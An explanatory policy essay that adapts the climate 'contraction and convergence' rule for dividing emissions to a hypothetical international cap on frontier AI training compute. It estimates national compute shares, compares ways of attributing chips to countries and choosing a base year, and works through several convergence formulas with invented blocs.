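# Contraction and convergence applied to frontier AI compute

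## Where contraction and convergence comes from and what a cap on AI compute would be

Contraction and convergence is a rule for dividing a limited total among countries. Aubrey Meyer and the Global Commons Institute, the campaigning organisation he directed, devised it in the early 1990s for greenhouse gas emissions. In the contraction, governments first agree how much the whole world may emit each year, then lower that total over time to a level they judge safe. In the convergence, they gradually change how they divide each year's total. Each country's share initially matches its existing emissions, so the United States gets many times more per person than India. The shares then shift every year until an agreed date, from which every country receives the same amount per inhabitant.

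AI could pose a similar problem. Several researchers and policy writers have proposed limits on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. If governments ever agreed on a worldwide total, they would have to decide who may use how much of it, when a handful of firms already do most of the advanced work. Contraction and convergence is one way they could divide the total.

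### The climate model

Contraction and convergence first sets a total for global emissions, based on a safety goal, which is the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere that countries are prepared to live with. It then divides that total among countries. *Keeping the climate in the common treasury* (Meyer, 2000) gives an example in which global emissions fall by 80% by 2060, and national shares converge by 2030 and stay proportional to population afterwards. A heavy emitter such as the United States then has to cut sharply, while Bangladesh can keep raising its emissions for a while even though the world total is falling.

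The Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & Convergence*, a briefing that collects explanations and endorsements of the model, includes Asian Development Bank figures of 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person for the United States, 6 for China and 1 for India. As a rough example, if the world total works out at 2 tonnes per person in the year when shares become equal, the American allowance per person will have fallen by nine-tenths and the Chinese one by two-thirds, while the Indian one will have doubled. After that, all three fall in line with the world total.

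The rule fixes only that shares per person end up equal. A World Bank summary reproduced in the briefing described the final level per person, the path towards it and the date as all negotiable. Using an illustrative budget of 680 billion tonnes of carbon, Meyer put the difference between converging by 2020 and converging by 2100 at 100 billion tonnes, or about 15% of the budget. He was willing to let countries trade their shares, provided that the trade started from equal rights and sped up the move away from fossil fuels. Critics had objected that allowances per person would reward countries for population growth, so the institute let users of the model pick a year after which extra people bring no extra allowance.

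Versions of the plan differ in how they set the starting shares. In Meyer's text of 2000, the shares start in proportion to income. In the United Nations' *World Economic and Social Survey 2009*, which the institute also reproduces, they start from past emissions, and this is the version most people mean. The survey describes the plan as a mixture of equal rights and "grandfathering", the practice of giving more to those who used more in the past.

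Meyer began his campaign in 1990. The institute built the calculating model over the next few years, in response to the UN climate convention of 1992, and then spent most of two decades collecting support for it. At a summit in Colombo in August 2008, the leaders of eight South Asian countries, including India and Pakistan, affirmed that "every citizen of this planet must have an equal share" of the atmosphere and endorsed the convergence of emissions per person. In February 2009 Adair Turner, who chaired the British government's independent climate committee, told a parliamentary committee that he could not imagine a fair and workable global deal that did not end with "roughly equal rights per capita to emit" by the middle of the century. A month later a second committee asked him whether a faster contraction would also require a faster convergence, and he agreed that it would.

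These quotations come from the Global Commons Institute's own campaign brochure, so they are likely to be selective. They also support the goal of equal shares more clearly than the method for reaching it. The Colombo statement, as the institute quotes it, gives no date or falling total, and Turner's remark would fit several other schemes that end in equal shares. Governments never wrote contraction and convergence into a climate treaty.

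### Compute, FLOP and frontier training runs

AI developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's internal numbers over a very large body of data until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users. Both are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of work, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A treaty would have to specify how precise the numbers are, since chips do low-precision arithmetic faster.

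A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale anyone has reached. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the largest runs close to 10^27 FLOP. They also estimate that a typical chatbot query takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP and that OpenAI handles some 2.5 billion prompts a day. At those rates, one run of 10^27 FLOP uses as much compute as roughly 500 days of OpenAI's traffic. The comparison is crude, and they call their inference estimate conservative, but it shows that a limit on training alone would leave out a very large use of compute.

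### A ceiling on each run, or a cap on the total

People use "compute cap" to mean either a per-run ceiling, which limits the size of any single training run and is the same for everyone, or an aggregate cap, which limits the total frontier compute the world uses in a year.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the first, despite its title. States would ban civilians and militaries from developing, possessing or using any AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules such as outside audits and security requirements. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, and Miotti expects the thresholds to fall because better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous systems with less compute. An international agency could lift the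 ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The 10^24 FLOP ceiling is about a thousandth of Bornstein and Bedi's 2026 figure for the largest training runs.

A ceiling on each run leaves no shares to divide, because it sets no total. Suppose one country carries out a thousand runs in a year, each just under 10^24 FLOP, and its neighbour carries out none. Both have complied, but the first has used nearly 10^27 FLOP and the second has no unused portion to claim, save or sell. Miotti touches on distribution in a separate article, under which states promise to work out ways of spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world. The newer draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would likewise halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities.

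An aggregate cap would limit the world's frontier training, for example to 10^28 FLOP a year. Any compute one country used would then be unavailable to the others, so someone would have to decide how much each country could use.

In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published a sketch of such a cap, Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. It borrows from the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Christoph credits that market with cutting the emissions it covers by roughly 47%, although regulators issued too many permits at first. He argues for capping compute because it is physical and countable, and because cloud providers already meter and bill it.

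A regulator would first define which training runs count as high-stakes, based on their compute and related signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute used for those runs over a given period and require developers to hold permits, in units of compute, for each run. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's risk, and their findings would help set a multiplier on the number of permits it needs. In an invented example, for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26. Developers could trade permits. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and money from permit auctions could pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them.

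Two features of this sketch matter if countries take the place of developers. First, because of the multiplier, the regulator caps risk-weighted compute rather than actual compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, the same stock of permits would cover 25% more actual FLOP. Second, the aggregate cap still needs a threshold for single runs, because the regulator has to know which runs to count. Christoph concedes that developers might split their work into pieces small enough to escape it. Without a ceiling on single runs, a country could also use its whole share for the year on one enormous run. Governments that feared the single most powerful model would probably want both the aggregate cap and the ceiling.

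Christoph's permits would go to developers. Poorer countries would get money from the auctions and a role in the auditing, but no compute of their own.

Bornstein and Bedi would also give allowances to companies, but for a different purpose, which is to make AI firms waste less electricity and help smaller firms compete. Their scheme covers only inference because they think a blanket cap that included training would be unrealistic and would damage research. Each company would receive free allowances equal to its output in FLOP multiplied by a benchmark for the electricity each FLOP should take and by an adjustment factor. An efficient company would have allowances left over to sell. They reject equal allowances for all companies as unfair to a firm like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, and they prefer free allowances to an auction because an auction might lead companies to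 move abroad.

This is not an aggregate cap in the sense needed here. A company that doubles its output qualifies for double the allowances, whatever its rivals do, so the total can grow with the industry. The argument against equal division is still relevant, because a government with large data centres could make it about its own users.

### Where compute caps stand at the end of 2026

Plans to slow AI down have moved into ordinary politics during 2026. An aggregate cap on compute has not come with them.

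The United States government opposes international limits of any kind. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Days later he and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on AI safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called earlier that month for slower AI development, but conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unachievable (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). Other governments are more willing. Twenty countries and the European Union have called for keeping AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight body, but The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* lists the United States, China and India as absent. India's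 absence may make the climate precedent harder to repeat, since its prime minister was one of the leaders behind the Colombo statement.

The most far-reaching bill in Congress, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no compute figure. The bill had poor prospects in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won the midterm elections, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

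People inside the industry have begun to propose limits too, mostly in units other than compute. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). A week later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law and rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported, but neither he nor Pachocki proposes a world total.

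Two plans from outside the companies do act on compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the fraction of its own compute that an AI company may spend on making models more capable, to 15% in their main example, with independent auditors checking the accounts. They roughly estimate that this would delay runaway AI progress by a year. The limit avoids an argument over shares only because it leaves existing shares unchanged, so a company with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps ten times the compute budget for research. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, proposes halting production of chips that can train frontier models while factories continue to make chips that can only run approved ones. Because that plan aims to end frontier training for a decade or more, it has no yearly compute budget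 for countries to divide.

No published text appears to apply contraction and convergence to compute. An adaptation has to combine parts that exist separately: a fixed total like Christoph's, a sharing rule like Meyer's, and countries as the holders of the shares. The terms carry over as follows.

| In the climate model | For compute |
|---|---|
| Safe concentration of greenhouse gases | No agreed equivalent |
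| What the world may emit in a year | Aggregate cap: the frontier compute the world may use in a year |
| Year whose actual emissions set the first shares | Base year: the year whose actual distribution of compute sets the first shares |
| A country's share of the year's emissions | Entitlement: the part of the cap that a country may use that year |
| Date from which shares are equal per person | Convergence year: the year from which entitlements follow population |

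The gap in the first row is serious. Meyer could start from a concentration of greenhouse gases and work back to a yearly total for emissions. Christoph, who likes the comparison with carbon, warns that "compute is not harm", and a government setting a compute cap would have to find its number some other way.

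## Who holds AI compute now, and how to fix the starting shares

Contraction and convergence would at first divide the cap according to how much compute each country already has. Climate negotiators could estimate national emissions from the coal, oil and gas that each country burned. AI compute has no comparable public accounts, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, explains that companies guard the size of their data centres, governments see it as a security matter, and countries do not report it in a common format.

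### National shares

The research organisation Epoch AI has published the newest estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises a database it opened in October 2026. Of all the AI compute supplied since 2022, an estimated 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 10% includes chips that China makes itself. The researchers worked mainly from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so most chips cross a border on the way to their buyer. Customs records show where the chips went, but not who uses them or whether they are still running, and they can miss smuggled chips.

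*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave an older estimate with a larger share for China, at about 15%, and about 75% for the United States, based on a list of known machines. Epoch AI estimated that the list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but thought the overall split was representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about China's data centres.

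Dividing a country's share of compute by its share of world population gives its compute per person, relative to the world average. The first three rows of the table use Epoch's 2026 shares. The European figure is an estimate from *Compute Forecast* by Europe 2031, a scenario project, and the figure for Africa and Latin America is from Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). Because the methods differ, the last two rows are only a rough guide.

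| | Share of compute | Share of people | Compute per person (world average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4% | 18 |
| China | 10% | 17% | 0.6 |
| Everyone else | 18% | 79% | 0.2 |
| Europe alone | 5% | 9% | 0.6 |
| Africa and Latin America alone | 3% | 27% | 0.1 |

Per person, the United States has about 30 times as much compute as China and about 80 times as much as everyone else. Europe and China each have a smaller share of the world's compute than of its people. The United States is the only large country that clearly gains from a slow convergence in compute. A slow convergence in greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, helps all rich countries, because as a group they emit more than an equal share.

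The World Bank's figures cover more of the poorer countries, but they count general internet servers, the 500 fastest supercomputers on a public list, and co-location data centres (where several customers rent space in one building), not AI chips. High-income countries have 97% of the listed supercomputing capacity and 77% of the co-location capacity. Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people but less than 0.1% of the co-location capacity, which is at most about a hundredth of the world average per person. China has only 2% of the capacity on the supercomputer list, which the World Bank considers too low, so these measures are a poor basis for entitlements. They are, however, consistent with Brookings's findings on the countries with the least compute. Only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, so about 160 countries would start with nothing if starting shares were based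 only on existing AI data centres.

To make the arithmetic of a treaty easier to follow, this example uses three invented blocs that roughly match the United States, China and everyone else in the 2025 estimates. Bloc A has 75% of compute and 4% of people, bloc B has 15% and 17%, and bloc C has 10% and 79%. Compute per person is about 19 times the world average in A, slightly below the average in B and about an eighth of it in C. Epoch's newer figures would give C 18% of compute rather than 10%, so the example somewhat overstates how far behind most of the world is.

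### Location, ownership and use

The shares also depend on the unit used. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. Analysts usually correct for this by counting in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Europe 2031 uses a different Epoch database, which tracks the owners of chips, and puts China at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts of electricity, since Chinese chips need more power for the same work. A cap in FLOP favours using H100-equivalents, but China would have a reason to prefer gigawatts, which give it a larger share.

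A treaty would also have to define which country each chip counts toward. Governments could count the chips on a country's territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use, including those they rent abroad.

Oracle's data centre at Batam could count towards the starting share of Indonesia, the United States or China, depending on whether compute is assigned by location, owner or user. Oracle, an American company, runs the site, and *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, says its tenants are probably Chinese. Suppose that the site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, that Oracle owns them, and that the world has 20 million. The site then accounts for 0.5% of the total, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year under a cap of 10^28.

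- **By location**, the 0.5% goes to Indonesia. For a country with about 3.5% of the world's people and few chips of its own, it could be a large part of the starting share.
- **By ownership**, it goes to the United States, which would barely notice it on top of 72%.
- **By use**, it goes to China and lifts its share from about 10% to 10.5%.

If each government chose the rule that suited it, all three could claim the same chips, and the shares would add up to more than 100%.

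How compute is attributed to countries matters less for the United States than for almost any other country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other American firms own chips too, so the American share by ownership is above 71%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so ownership is a poor guide to who does frontier work.

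Counting compute by who uses it, rather than by where it is located, would greatly change the shares of China and Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, mostly in Johor in southern Malaysia. Counting by use would therefore raise China's compute by a quarter and take away most of Malaysia's. ChinaTalk also estimates that sites in Johor and Batam with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, nearly all of them probably in Johor. Even if the world's stock had tripled to 60 million by then, Johor's new chips would make up about 1% of it, while Malaysia has only about 0.4% of the world's people. Malaysia therefore already has more than an equal share by location and would have to give some of it up as shares converged, although Chinese companies do most of the computing.

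The Gulf states could end up in the same position. The United Arab Emirates has little more than 0.1% of the world's people, but it has announced projects totalling 5 gigawatts. If developers build all of it, that would be over 1% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 expects worldwide in 2031. If an American company owned such a campus and used it for its own models, the campus would count toward the Emirates' share when compute is assigned by location, and toward the American share when it is assigned by owner or by user.

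Counting compute by use would do little to raise the poorest countries' starting shares, at least if use means renting from the cloud. According to the World Bank, high-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, lower-middle-income countries bought 2%, and low-income countries bought almost none.

Use is also the easiest of the three to change from outside. In early November 2026, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, a Chinese technology company. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule, effective three days later, that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule classifies customers by their ultimate parent company, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting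 through a foreign subsidiary. In effect, the American government already counts compute by use when the user is Chinese. If starting shares were based on use in a base year, it could reduce China's share by refusing licences.

Location is probably the most workable rule, because a government can enforce it by inspecting buildings on its own territory and cutting off their electricity. This doesn't mean the chips belong to the host country in any deeper sense. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish where companies have their headquarters from where they operate, and warn that neither connection alone proves government control. They link Swiss-headquartered companies to nine roles in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory to only one. A treaty that assigned shares by location could soften the rule by letting a host transfer part of its entitlement to the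 tenant's country.

### A cap on frontier use alone

These shares describe all AI compute, but the cap would cover only frontier compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10–15%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. The author calls the estimates more tentative than Epoch's usual work, and the figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies use their chips for many other things.

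A cap on frontier use would therefore leave most compute uncapped. This would help a latecomer that mainly wants to run existing models in its hospitals and offices, because it would need no entitlement to do so. But its starting share of the capped part would be smaller. All five of those laboratories are American, and in a chart by Poleg based on Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute for frontier models. Bloc C would then start with close to zero rather than 10%.

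A company that had used up its entitlement could also quietly train frontier models on its uncapped chips, since the same chips can rank videos one month and train a model the next. The American rental rule already has this weakness, because it exempts chips used only to run commercial recommender systems. ChinaTalk raises concerns about how officials will interpret and check that exemption, since the company with the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

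The gap between the two kinds of cap may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five, according to a calculation published by Epoch.

### The base year

Governments also have to choose a date for measuring the starting shares, and a later date favors the United States because its share of new compute has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, gives the United States 60–63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The United States would start with a little over 60% if the count covered all chips supplied by the end of 2024, and 72% if it ran to mid-2026.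 Under a cap of 10^28 FLOP a year, that difference of about ten percentage points is about 10^27 FLOP a year, roughly one training run of the largest size that Bornstein and Bedi describe.

Announcing a future base year would give countries an incentive to build quickly before it arrives. For example, if a country had 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, adding another million before the deadline would raise its share from 10% to about 14%, provided nobody else built. It would keep some of that advantage every year until shares converged. Every other country would have the same incentive. If they all expanded by half, their shares would not change, but a treaty meant to limit compute would start with 30 million H100-equivalents in the world instead of 20 million.

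The rush might produce fewer extra chips than this because, as Europe 2031 notes, factories already make AI chips at close to full capacity. Countries would mostly bid against each other for the same chips, which favours the richest buyers and whoever controls exports. A latecomer might be unable to hurry even if it wanted to. When ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, American officials sent the applications back without a decision. Companies could also raise their numbers without buying anything, for example by relabelling ordinary work as frontier work or, if the treaty counted FLOP used, by running pointless calculations.

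A past base year, such as 2024, removes these incentives because nobody can go back and add chips to it. But it depends on records, which are poor. Epoch's list of supercomputers put three-quarters of performance in the United States in early 2025, while its customs data imply that the US share of chips supplied up to a few months earlier was little more than 60%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, but expresses confidence in that number only to within a factor of ten.

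Smuggling explains part of the uncertainty. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch's broader estimate is that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute China has. If the world total is 20 million, leaving out those 660,000 would cut China's starting share from about 10% to 7%. To claim them, China would have to document purchases that broke American export controls, and the United States would have to accept smuggled chips as grounds for a larger entitlement.

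Inspectors could partly reconstruct the stock of chips at the base date by counting the chips that exist when the treaty begins and subtracting those made since that date. They would still have trouble proving where an older chip was at the time.

An old base date also leaves out most of today's compute. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a base date two years ago would cover only about a sixth of the compute that companies have bought by now, and would miss everything that India, Brazil or the Gulf states have built since. If past holdings should count at all, which is disputed, the least bad base year is probably the last full year before governments announce that they are negotiating. After the announcement, nobody could inflate their holdings for that year, and it would be recent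 enough for inspectors to find most of the chips.

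## The convergence formula, worked through with compute shares

Once governments have agreed on starting shares, they need a rule for moving from those to equal shares per person. Contraction and convergence allocates part of each year's cap to countries in proportion to the compute they had in the base year, and the rest in proportion to their population. The fraction allocated by population, called the population weight, rises from zero in the base year to 1 in the convergence year.

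In symbols, a country's entitlement E in year t is

E(t) = K(t) × [(1 − w(t)) × s(0) + w(t) × p]

Here K(t) is the cap for that year, s(0) is the country's share of compute in the base year, p is its share of world population and w(t) is the population weight. The part in square brackets is the country's share of the cap.

Suppose the cap stays at 10^28 FLOP a year, the three blocs converge over ten years, and the population weight rises by 0.1 each year. In year one, nine-tenths of the cap follows the base-year shares. Bloc A, with 75% of compute and 4% of people, gets 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 4%, which is 67.9% of the cap, or 6.79 × 10^27 FLOP. By year five the weight is 0.5, so A's share is halfway between 75% and 4%, at 39.5%. B gets 16% and C gets 44.5%. Per person, A still gets about 18 times as much as C, down from nearly 150 times at the start.

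A country with 1% of the world's people and no AI data centres would get 0.1% of the cap in year one, or 10^25 FLOP. Its entitlement would grow by the same amount every year until it reached 10^26 FLOP.

The shares always add up to 100%, because the base-year shares and the population shares both do. Countries also gain nothing by merging or splitting up. For example, the European Union's entitlement as a single party would equal the sum of its members' entitlements.

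The size of the cap does not affect the shares. *Contraction and Convergence*, a 1996 draft climate protocol from the Global Commons Institute (GCI), used this by having scientists review the world total every year while the national percentages stayed fixed in tables attached to the treaty. The same arrangement would suit compute even better, since nobody knows what total is safe and governments would probably revise it often. They could do so without renegotiating each country's share.

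Bloc B has little to gain or lose from the schedule because its share only moves between 15% and 17%, so the argument is almost entirely between A and C. This depends on the 2025 estimates used in the example. If B started with 10%, Epoch AI's newer figure for China, it would gain seven points by the convergence year and would have a reason to want them early.

### Two ways to write the rule

The formula above comes from LIMITS, an EU-funded research project that used it to divide future emissions among world regions. *The distribution of the major economies' effort in the Durban platform scenarios* (Tavoni, Kriegler and colleagues, 2013) found that schemes for sharing out emissions would not settle how to distribute the costs of cutting them. Sharing out compute would also leave the distribution of costs unsettled, since whoever is entitled to use 10^26 FLOP still has to pay for the chips.

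GCI's own formula looks different. It starts each year from the previous year's share, not from the base year. GCI's *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of "Contraction and Convergence"*, a paper from 1998, gives a version equivalent to this:

s(t) = s(t − 1) − v(t) × [s(t − 1) − p]

The square brackets contain the gap between the country's latest share and its population share. Each year the country closes a fraction v(t) of the remaining gap. In the convergence year v is 1, so the country closes all of it.

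*Resource Sharing Models* (Wittmann 2021), a mathematical comparison of rules for dividing emissions, presents both forms and lists two schedules for GCI's version. On the linear schedule, v rises in equal steps (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on over ten years). On the exponential schedule, v starts very small and grows by a constant percentage each year. With GCI's exponential parameter, a, set to 4, Bloc A's share of the cap is as follows:

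| Year | Base-year form, linear | GCI's form, linear | GCI's form, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 39.8% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 46.6% | 25.5% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 14.7% | 52.9% |
| 6 | 32.4% | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| 7 | 25.3% | 5.3% | 31.3% |
| 8 | 18.2% | 4.3% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

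All three schedules have the same base year, convergence year and cap. Yet in year five, A could have from about 15% to about 53% of the world's frontier compute, depending on the schedule. The difference is 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in that year alone, nearly four training runs of the largest size Bornstein and Bedi describe.

The two schedules are linear in different quantities. In the base-year form, the population weight rises linearly, so A loses the same 7.1 points every year. In GCI's form, the fraction of the remaining gap that A must close rises linearly. A closes 10% of the gap in year one, 20% of what remains in year two, 30% of what remains in year three, and so on. Because these cuts compound, A has lost 85% of its excess over an equal share by year five.

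GCI may never have intended this. Its 1998 paper says that users can choose to converge linearly but gives no formula for doing so, and the schedule in the table is Wittmann's reading. *Convergence formula*, a help page for the Java Climate Model, a climate calculator, also starts from the previous year's share, but its linear option divides the remaining gap by the number of years left. A country ten years from convergence closes a tenth of the gap, then a ninth of what remains, then an eighth. This brings A down by 7.1 points a year, as in the base-year form. Negotiators who agreed on "linear convergence from last year's shares" could therefore have different schedules in mind, with A's share in year five at 39.5% under the Java Climate Model's version and 14.7% under Wittmann's.

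### Converting one form into the other

Wittmann proves that the calculator's result holds in general. For any schedule in one form, there is a schedule in the other form that gives each country the same share in every year as the first schedule.

The proof is easiest to follow by tracking the gap between a country's share and its population share. In GCI's form, a country that closes a fraction v of the gap keeps 1 − v of it. After several years, the part of the original gap that remains is the product of all those fractions. In the base-year form, the part that remains is simply 1 − w(t). The two forms agree whenever these are equal:

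1 − w(t) = (1 − v(1)) × (1 − v(2)) × … × (1 − v(t))

For GCI's linear schedule at year five, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.15. The population weight is therefore about 0.85, even though v is 0.5. A's compute share started 71 points above its 4% population share. About 15% of that gap remains, or 10.7 points, so A's compute share is now 14.7%.

The reverse conversion recovers v by comparing each year's remaining gap with the previous year's. On the straight line in the base-year form, the gap shrinks from 60% of its original size in year four to 50% in year five. The country has closed a sixth of the year-four gap, so v(5) is 1/6. Wittmann proves the first conversion by induction on the year, then solves the same equation for v.

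The proof assumes that each country's share of world population stays constant. If population shares change, earlier population figures still affect the result in GCI's form, because it uses the previous year's share, while the base-year form uses only the newest figures. Over ten years this would make little difference.

Either form can produce any result that the other can, so governments should argue over the population weight for each year, which determines the shares, rather than over which form to use. The base-year form is better for a treaty, if only because a minister can see the weight directly in the formula.

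### Why a = 4 is not balanced over ten years

GCI's exponential schedule sets the fraction of the gap to close as

v(t) = e^(−a × (1 − t/n))

where n is the number of annual steps from the base year to the convergence year, and e is about 2.718. The setting a controls the timing. A higher value leaves more of the change until late in the period. GCI advised that "choosing a=4 gives an even balance" between early and late change.

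But it covered the years 2000 to 2045, which give 45 annual steps. If A, B and C converged over that period, A would close about 74% of its gap in the first 22 years and would then have about 22% of the cap. Over ten years with the same setting, A closes only 31% of its gap by the halfway point and still has 53% of the cap.

At the halfway point of either period, v is about 13.5% and has followed the same curve. But by then the long period has had about 22 adjustments and the short one only five, and each adjustment removes part of the gap. If the three blocs revised their shares every quarter instead of every year, keeping the ten-year period and a = 4, A would have about 24% at the five-year mark instead of 53%.

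GCI doesn't explain how it measured balance. Even over 45 years, countries close half the gap after about 16 years, well before the midpoint. Over ten annual steps, a setting of 3 comes much closer to closing half the gap by the midpoint, with A at 38% in year five. The Java Climate Model uses 6 by default. In GCI's formula over ten years, a setting of 6 would leave A with 68% in year five and 19% in year nine, before dropping to 4% in year ten.

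A slow start can be preferable because, as *Convergence formula* points out, the linear rule creates a sharp kink in the first year for some countries, while the exponential rule eases them in but requires a steeper drop later. With a level cap, A would have to cut its frontier compute by 9.5% in year one under the linear rule, but by less than 3% under the exponential rule with a = 4. Under the exponential rule, its share of the world's compute would then fall by about 12 percentage points in year seven and again in year eight. Both A's government and the other countries would have to trust that A's later governments would accept those cuts.

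The exponential schedule also gives latecomers less compute early on. The country with 1% of the world's people and no data centres would get about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in year one, roughly a quarter of its allocation under the linear schedule.

### Schedules tied to the cap or to actual use

Wittmann and two other climate researchers developed the Regensburg formula, in which the population weight equals the fraction of the planned global cut that countries have already made, rather than depending on the date. If the world total is due to fall from 10 units to 4 and currently stands at 7, the cut is half complete. Every country is then halfway between the amount it emitted in the base year and the amount due to it in the convergence year.

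This has some appeal, because no country can claim that it is cutting faster than the world as a whole. But it doesn't work with a level cap, because the planned cut is zero and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Governments that chose a level cap for compute would need a schedule based on dates.

Another variant, which Höhne and colleagues proposed for the climate in 2006, leaves countries unrestricted while their emissions per person are below a threshold close to the world average. Countries above the threshold divide the rest of the global emissions budget using GCI's rule. The proposal contained no formulas, so Wittmann gives his own interpretation, using 95% of the average as an example threshold.

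Applied to compute, this would exempt B and C at first, since both are below the threshold. Only A would be restricted, and it would get whatever the others didn't use. B would also be restricted once its use passed about 16% of the cap, which is 95% of its population share. C could keep growing until it used 75% of the cap. This version might appeal to a latecomer that expects to build quickly, because it wouldn't have to wait for the population weight to rise. But if C built nothing, A would keep almost everything, however many years passed. Under the ordinary formula, C's entitlement grows even if it has no data centres.

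### How much each bloc gets over ten years

A share in a single year says little about the total that a country receives. For that, Wittmann defines a weight covering the whole period, the cumulative population weight. It is the fraction of all the compute allowed over the period that countries divide by population. One multiplies each year's population weight by that year's cap, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the caps:

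W = [w(1) × K(1) + … + w(n) × K(n)] ÷ [K(1) + … + K(n)]

With a constant cap, this is the average of the yearly weights. On the straight line, the weights rise from 0.1 to 1 and average 0.55. The average is slightly above a half because the ten years include the convergence year, when the weight is 1, but not the base year, when it is 0. A falling cap would lower the figure and a growing cap would raise it.

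A's share of the ten-year total is then 0.45 × 75% + 0.55 × 4%, or about 36%. Under a cap of 10^28 FLOP a year, the total is 10^29 FLOP and A receives 3.6 × 10^28. If the blocs had divided the cap equally per person from the first year, A would have received 0.4 × 10^28. The gradual transition gives A an extra 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP, enough for 32 training runs of 10^27 FLOP each. Nearly all of this comes from C's share, because B receives 16% of the total, about one percentage point less than its population share.

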